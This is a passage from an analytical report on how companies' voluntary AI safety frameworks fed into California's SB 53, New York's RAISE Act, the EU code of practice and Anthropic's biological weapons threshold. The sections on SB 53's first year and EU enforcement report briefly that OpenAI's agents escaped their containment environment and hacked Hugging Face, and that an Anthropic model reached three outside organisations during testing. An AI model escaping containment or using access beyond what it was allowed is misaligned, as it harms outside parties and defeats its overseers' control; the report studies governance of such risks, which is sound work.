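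Whistleblower protection is also narrower than it appears. The act lets employees report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general without retaliation, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that had narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a legal violation. Breaking the company's own framework is now a legal violation, so an engineer outside the safety team is protected when reporting such a breach. That engineer has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no rule, and the new protection does not cover contractors, who do much of the outside testing.

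Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the penalty, and far less for the leading ones.

### What the statute took from the frameworks

| Subject | Voluntary frameworks | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Each company chooses its own | Each company still chooses, and must describe its thresholds publicly |
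| Safeguards | Some companies name a level to reach, such as ASL-3 | The company describes how it applies safeguards; **no required level** |
| Timing of tests | Anthropic in 2023: every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute | No testing schedule |
| Pausing | Seoul: no development or deployment if the company cannot mitigate the risks | **No duty to pause** |
| Outside checks | Scarce | The company describes how it uses third parties; no required audit |
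| Changing the document | Anthropic in 2023: the board decides after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| Breaking a promise | No specific legal penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |

Lawmakers adopted almost all of the frameworks' structure. SB 53 covers thresholds, tests, safeguards and updates in roughly the order that METR and Anthropic had used. But lawmakers left out what made a framework an if-then commitment, because SB 53 requires a company to explain how it handles the "if" and the "then" without setting either. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards and required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

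The words "comply with" make a framework's promises enforceable in California for as long as they stay in the document. This would include a company's promise to stop training when its security is inadequate. The company can remove the promise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment in 2026, provided it explains why.

This makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to delay releasing any model that crosses a biological weapons threshold until outside experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it, while another promises to "consider additional measures as appropriate". If both release equally dangerous models without further testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of similarly vague wording before the act took effect, and the act gives companies a new reason to use it.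 Publishing the frameworks weakens this incentive somewhat, since anyone can compare two of them and ask why one is so much weaker.

The act also doesn't set a common scale for danger. Companies can keep using "critical" for different levels, because each must comply only with its own definition. Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of which models and developers the act covers, but it doesn't have to recommend what should count as too dangerous.

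### What lawmakers removed

An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to what critics of the frameworks wanted. It required annual independent audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the same committee's earlier analysis. It also set a maximum penalty of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million, gave contractors whistleblower protection, and let the attorney general change which developers were covered.

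Legislators dropped all of this "to address opposition concerns", in the Assembly committee's words. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to cases where harm had occurred, and moved companies' assessments of internal models from public documents to confidential filings. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

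Even so, trade groups did not endorse the result. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the September version. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to the revenue threshold, because a small company might build a dangerous model, as they thought DeepSeek in China had shown was possible. (The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the latest amendments.)

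Companies with voluntary frameworks thus belonged to associations that opposed a legal duty to publish and follow such frameworks. The associations' objections were mostly about fines, secrecy and scope rather than the idea of a framework, which suggests there was consensus on terms but not on a rule.

### New York's ban on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. The bill was much stronger than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It also prohibited the developer from deploying a model if doing so would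 create such a risk. The attorney general could seek an injunction to enforce the prohibition.

The act also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to show the attorney general the full safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. It could cover small models made by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one, if the company had spent more than $5 million on computing power for the distillation.

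Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, only after lawmakers agreed to replace it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no company has had to obey any version of the Act.

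| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Enough to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm | Those in the company's own framework | Those in the company's own framework |
| Releasing a dangerous model | **Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable** | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Court orders to stop violations | Yes | Not in the act | Only to protect whistleblowers |
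| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Power to write detailed rules | None | Yes | Very limited |

New York's amendments removed the power to keep dangerous models off the market. According to the text from the New York State Senate, they repealed the whole article and replaced it with a near copy of California's law, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the sentence about voluntary frameworks.

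A new clause bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It does not replace the ban, because the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and nothing about whether its models are safe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the cost of running the scheme. New York can use the statements to find out who is responsible for a model, but the clause gives it no grounds to refuse a company that has filed one.

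Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit, because "unreasonable risk" would have left developers guessing what a court would accept. Campos had criticised the same kind of vagueness in Anthropic's first policy. New York could have defined the term, perhaps by setting a maximum probability of critical harm or listing minimum safeguards, but legislators and the governor instead removed the duty that depended on it.

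New York's law kept a few advantages over California's. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and it has three days to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, will supervise the law. The office can write rules and consider requiring further disclosures, such as information after an incident. It might use these powers to make companies describe their thresholds in comparable terms, which would be a start on a common scale. It would struggle to require a particular safeguard, because its powers exist to implement a transparency law.

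### Why these laws passed

The clearest evidence that the frameworks mattered is in SB 53, whose findings state that the major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". The same finding adds that reporting has to be mandatory because not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. Hubinger predicted almost exactly this argument in 2023.

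Anthropic made the same case in its letter of support, which the Assembly committee printed. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and other leading companies already followed, and that without the law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. It also praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic was the only leading model developer on the committee's list of supporters.

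After the veto, Governor Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley for evidence. The group published the final version of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. The group concluded that the state should obtain what developers know about their models, and recommended transparency, incident reports and independent evaluation.

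According to the report, an employee who sees a company release a model in breach of its own voluntary safety policy may have no protection for reporting it, because the breach may not be illegal. SB 53 solves that problem by making such a breach illegal. An idea from the voluntary frameworks thus passed through an expert report into a statute.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits the report with the approach in its title, in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and then checks what they say. Governments face an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing more evidence. The paper is not a detached account, because Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, also helped to lead the California group and has since joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's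 advisers has joined OpenAI. But its description of the law's purpose matches the law's own findings. Legislators who doubted that a catastrophe was likely could vote for SB 53 as a way to learn whether it was, so the law's passage is weak evidence of consensus on the risk.

Lawmakers did not follow all of the report's advice. They dropped the audits, even though the report had stressed independent evaluation. They also kept the revenue threshold and raised it, despite the report's caution against thresholds based on a developer's size. Dropping the audits pleased the bill's opponents, so they seem to have had more influence on that point than the report did.

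Removing the provisions that industry had fought looks like the most important reason that the California and New York bills became law in 2025 and 2026. SB 1047 and SB 53 both required developers to have safety protocols, so that requirement cannot by itself explain why one failed and the other passed. The number of companies with frameworks grew from three to twelve by 2025, but when New York's legislature passed a ban on dangerous releases with all twelve already in place, Hochul still would not accept it. In both states, the governor finally approved a text with no required level of safety, no ban on dangerous releases and much smaller penalties. Two states are a small sample, however, and Hochul was also deciding during a fight over federal preemption, which would override state AI laws.

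California would probably have passed some transparency law without the frameworks. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and bans on misleading statements come from older industries, and the legislature had been willing to pass a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. But the central clause of SB 53 depends on a type of document that companies had already created. Without it, legislators would have had to write the precautions themselves, which was what the governor and the industry disliked about SB 1047, or order companies to invent such a document. Anthropic could not have told them that they were only formalising existing practice. The frameworks probably made a modest law easier to pass and gave it most of its content, but did little to help a strong one pass.

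The voluntary frameworks may even have made a strong law harder to pass. A governor who can sign a law that copies industry practice has less need to sign one that goes beyond it. In New York, however, California's SB 53 displaced a stronger law more clearly than the frameworks did. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended act closely tracks California's, and Hochul had made her signature conditional on changes. Without SB 53, she would have had no ready-made weaker text to ask for, and she might have accepted more of the original bill or vetoed it.

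Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, with duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The disclosure duty has spread quickly, but no state has yet enacted and kept a ban like New York's.

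### SB 53 in its first year

The first prominent test of SB 53 came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho reported in September. Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

The narrow definition of an incident explains the gap. Nobody had died or suffered bodily injury, and property damage had not approached $1 billion. New York's original act would very probably have covered the case. Its definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That act would have applied from March 2026 on its original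 timetable. The amended version uses California's definition, so New York's shorter deadline will not apply to a similar event in 2027.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta could seek penalties under SB 53 if OpenAI failed to follow its own framework or misled the public about its safeguards, even though the company had no duty to report the hack. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have brought a penalty case under the act against any company.

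The act has also had little time to produce evidence, which was its main purpose. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature an annual summary of incidents, with company names removed and the figures combined. Outsiders could use it to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but it will be much less useful for judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

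In December 2026, California Attorney General Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill for AI "speed limits". CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes it as an attempt to slow AI development and manage its risks. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports other new bills on AI that improves itself and on independent oversight of frontier developers. Citing the Hugging Face incident, a lawyer told Newsweek there was "more consensus than ever that the frontier needs to be paced".

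If these bills pass, defenders of the original theory can fairly say that a weak law came first and a stronger one followed within a few years. But public accidents did more to prompt the bills than any company's announcement that a model had crossed a threshold, and SB 53 had not required anyone to report the accident that the lawyer cited. The proposal for independent oversight also revives an idea that legislators had dropped from SB 53 fifteen months earlier.

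## The European Union's code of practice

In the European Union, lawmaking began before companies had published safety frameworks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published the first framework. The European Parliament had also voted for duties on developers of general-purpose models by June 2023, before Anthropic's framework appeared. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for the most capable models were so general that companies needed a further document to know how to comply. Independent experts wrote that document, the code of practice, in 2024 and 2025, when they could already read several companies' frameworks.

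### The Act, the code and the AI Office

The AI Act sets extra duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The central duties, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), are to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattack.

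SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, while the AI Act requires them to reduce the risk but does not state how much risk may remain.

The code offers one way to meet these duties. Companies may sign it or show in some other way that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states that following the code creates a presumption that the company complies with the Act. But in the code itself, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could follow the code and still lose a case.

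The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. These powers go well beyond SB 53's small fines, and they let the European Union keep a dangerous model off the market, a power that California and New York both gave up.

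### Inside the Safety and Security chapter

The code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter covers what a company does from writing a framework to reporting accidents.

| Part of the chapter | What a signatory does | Compared with company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Sets out its tests, risk tiers and safeguards, and forecasts when its models will reach the next tier | Similar, with an added forecast |
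| Finding risks | Examines four listed risks and searches for others | Similar list; **the search goes further** |
| Accepting risks | Defines measurable tiers and decides which risks are acceptable | Similar |
| Safeguards | Makes them robust against attackers, and guards the weights against thieves and insiders | Similar |
| Outside testing | Has independent experts test the model, with some exceptions | **Goes further** |
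| Model report | Gives the AI Office its test results and its reasons for releasing the model | **Goes further** |
| Responsibility | Names who manages risk, who monitors it and who checks the work | **Goes further** |
| Incidents | Notifies the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | **Goes further** |

Under the code, a company must finish its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The company must also run light tests throughout development, at points it chooses and justifies. Anthropic's first policy was stricter about timing because it set a fixed testing schedule.

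Every signatory must then examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look systematically for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Most company frameworks had neglected this kind of search.

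Next, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The code accepts either a number or a word such as "moderate", so it allows the same vagueness that Campos criticised in Anthropic's first policy.

The company compares the result with its risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie above what the model can do now. Suppose a company sets its second biological tier at the point where a model helps novices produce a known pathogen, and a new model reaches it. The company must already have described the safeguards that this tier requires. It must also add a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or users get around the safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed and must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

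This is an if-then commitment in which the company still chooses both the condition and the response. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies set their criteria in advance, because they then cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This is better than deciding afterwards, but CSET overstates the benefit, because a company can still relax a threshold by updating its framework. The code makes this hard to do secretly by requiring the company to explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office.

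The code's security requirements are unusually concrete. A company must protect its models from insiders and from outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on an attack. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed at much the same attackers but gave no figures. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one anyone can download, so this requirement, like Meta's threshold, can weaken when a competitor releases a powerful model for download.

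Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one that the company has reason to consider safe, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The company sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can judge some of the evidence for themselves.

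The public gets much less information than the regulator. A company must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive material. Under the code, companies give test results to a regulator, which may be enough for good enforcement but does little to build wider consensus on the risk.

The code's rules on responsibility draw more on older industries. For example, the code recommends that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how these rules reflect the best practices of other safety-critical industries.

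After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights, which SB 53 covers much more narrowly.

### Who wrote it and who signed

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code, nine of them for this chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported California's SB 1047, and Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote *Trust but Verify*. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Drafting took nine months and several rounds of comments. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks later than planned, as Jackson (2025) noted in *Europe's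 General-Purpose AI Rulebook*.

The participants disagreed about what systemic risk meant. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to issues such as fundamental rights. Under the compromise, companies must consider fundamental rights among the broad types of risk, but the four risks that every company must examine hardly cover them. Those four closely match the risks listed in the companies' own frameworks.

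Meta wanted a narrower code and refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. He added that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which is a strong incentive to sign even without force.

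Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21, plus xAI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the list, but Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not. The total is a poor guide to how many companies the Safety and Security chapter covers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models subject to the chapter. Many of the smaller signatories promised to follow rules that did not yet apply to them. The drafters also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

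Meta published a safety framework after the Seoul commitments but declined to sign the European code. Mistral had not published a framework, but by signing the code it agreed to write one for any model with systemic risk and show it to the AI Office. Both companies have to satisfy the Act anyway. Mistral probably signed because the code was the easiest way to do that, while Meta chose to comply without it.

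### Enforcement to December 2026

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not penalise anyone for the first year. It held "technical compliance dialogues" instead, which remain its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The European Union also amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. High-risk systems are a separate category from general-purpose models and are defined mainly by how people use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the office's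 powers over general-purpose models. Those powers began on schedule.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial press. That does not prove that OpenAI broke the code, since it may have published the post within the five days allowed for a cyberattack. It may also have believed that the duty did not cover a model still being tested.

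On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In October it emerged that the office had also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In a further round in November, it asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

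On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after the powers began, the Commission had opened no formal investigation of either company over these incidents.

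Any case would have to deal with the Act's research exemption, because both incidents happened during testing. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers them, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it may cover even models that a company never releases. If the doubters are right, the code's promises about a model's whole life would be much harder to enforce before release, when some of the most serious accidents so far have happened.

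Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The chapter's drafters had supported a safety unit of 100. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

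### Whether company practice helped or lowered the standard

The voluntary frameworks did not cause Europe to regulate, since the political push came first. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, so companies would have faced binding duties even if nobody had published a framework.

Companies' voluntary frameworks probably explain a good part of what the code contains. Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention capability tiers, safeguards matched to each tier, or a decision about whether to proceed, all of which companies had been using since 2023. The drafters credited feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, so the resemblance suggests borrowing but does not prove it. The code and the company frameworks are certainly compatible. METR (2025) produced a sample framework for companies that draws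 first on the code and second on METR's own survey of company policies. By then, developers could base their frameworks on the code, so each was influencing the other.

On a less favourable reading, the companies limit how demanding the code can be. The code defines "best practice" as whatever developers of systemic-risk models accept as best. Most frameworks had scored poorly with Stelling and colleagues, so an accepted practice could be very weak. The code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, which was one of the areas where the frameworks were weakest. Critics can also quote Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. While urging companies to sign, she called the code "aligned with" the needs of the AI stakeholders who had helped to design it, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code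 of practice*.

The definition matters less than it seems to, because the code requires tests and risk modelling to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. The code also sets higher standards than most companies were meeting for outside testing, internal responsibility and incident reports. If company practice had generally limited what the code could require, those parts would probably have been weak too.

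The criticism is stronger on acceptable risk, where the code gives companies almost as much freedom as they had given themselves. But the drafters had few sources for a limit other than the companies' own policies. The Act contained none, and governments had not produced the shared thresholds they had planned in Seoul. A limit set by the drafters alone would also have strengthened Meta's complaint that the code went beyond the law. The AI Office can still order a particular company to reduce a particular risk, so the EU's first official limit on acceptable risk may come from an enforcement case.

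## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold

California, New York and the European Union all borrowed terms from company frameworks. The designers of those frameworks had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would create consensus on the risk. The closest test of this so far began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

### What the threshold was for

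By then Anthropic had reworded the threshold from its 2023 policy. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reached the threshold if it could give people with only a basic technical education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic focused its own testing on biology, where an attack could spread far beyond its first victims, and relied on government partners for nuclear risks.

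Anthropic's policy required the ASL-3 safeguards for any model that crossed the threshold and, by then, for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Crossing the threshold was also meant to start Anthropic's campaign for action beyond the company.

A company can protect a model because it might be dangerous, but it will struggle to persuade a sceptical competitor or senator without evidence that the model is dangerous. A model of uncertain danger therefore triggers the company's safeguards without providing the evidence needed to build consensus for regulation.

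### What the tests found in May 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes most of the company's biology tests and the results that would have worried it. Anthropic kept some thresholds and scores secret for safety reasons.

| Test | Anthropic's mark for concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People plan how to acquire a weapon, with or without the model | Plans with the model score 5 times as high; up to 2.8 times is acceptable | 2.53 times |
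| The model completes two long virology tasks | Above 0.80; below 0.50 is acceptable | **0.83** and 0.72 |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1 percent, the average for experts | **Above the mark**, like the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of questions about laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
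| Biosecurity experts question the model for three days | No fixed mark | Substantially more risk at some stages, but critical errors remain |

The planning exercise came closest to the threat. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, compared with 63 percent for those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, though every plan contained at least one critical failure.

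The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 mark, so on this test alone Anthropic could have cleared the model. But both averages had a margin of 13 points either way. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been above 2.8.

The test also could not have clearly shown that the model was dangerous. With the control group at 25 percent, a fivefold improvement would have required a score of 125 percent. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Anthropic had deliberately favoured tests that could show a model was safe, which is sensible for a company deciding whether it may release a model but a poor way to collect evidence that would persuade others a model is dangerous.

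Some of the other tests were no longer informative. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, and Anthropic had released that model under ASL-2. Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

Anthropic concluded that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and called the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below it. It also released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. People using that model had scored 42 percent in the planning exercise, 1.70 times the control group's score.

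Anthropic had also partly made the decision before the results came in. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it resolved to launch its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not established that the model needed those protections. It wanted them ready early, with time to improve them. This was prudent, but it makes the activation weaker evidence about the model, since Anthropic would have activated the safeguards anyway.

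Within weeks, Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) examined whether such tests measure what a real attacker could do. Anthropic had conceded that it did not know how a better score on a written plan translates into a better chance of building a weapon.

### The safeguards themselves

The threshold changed Anthropic's own practices, whatever it failed to do elsewhere. The company built classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content about weapons. It offered rewards to outsiders who could find a general way around them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so copying a file as large as the weights would take long enough to give the company a chance to notice.

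From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the roughly 50,000 contractors who rate and test the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### OpenAI reaches the same position

OpenAI made a very similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) introduced a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology, its level for models that give novices meaningful help. It wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It used almost the same words for GPT-5 that summer.

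Two competitors with different frameworks looked at different models, and both chose stronger safeguards. Both thought the danger plausible enough to spend money and annoy some legitimate customers, a willingness that a published framework alone cannot show. But they agreed only on how to act under uncertainty. Neither company had a finding that it could take to a legislature, and a sceptic could quote either of them in support of doing nothing.

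### Looking for stronger evidence

Better evidence would have to come from people working in a laboratory. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, and experts disagree about how far the lack of it would stop a novice who has good written instructions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory trial that the company ran with eight people in 2024. The AI made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The trial was too small and its tasks were too basic to settle much.

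The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers that July and found that only Anthropic had reported a controlled trial of how much its model helped people work towards a biological weapon. That trial was the planning exercise.

Anthropic also said that it was co-sponsoring a much larger laboratory study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. This was almost certainly the trial that the research organisation Active Site published on 18 February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The paper's acknowledgements list both funders and thank Anthropic staff for help with the design and operations. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped.

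The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The first group, of 76, could use the internet. The second, of 77, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants in both groups worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for the skills of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

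Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success about two-thirds of the time.

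The other results mildly suggested that AI was useful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group, and tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a pooled analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group found AI less helpful at the end than in the second week.

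The top of that range is below 2.8, the multiple that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in the planning exercise. I don't think this is enough to show that the models of mid-2025 were safe in this respect, because the two trials measured different things, and Hong and colleagues cautioned against reading their result as a worst case. Their participants did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project, which makes a real attack harder than the trial. But a determined attacker might also be much better at using AI than a student with four hours of training, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model an image of their work.

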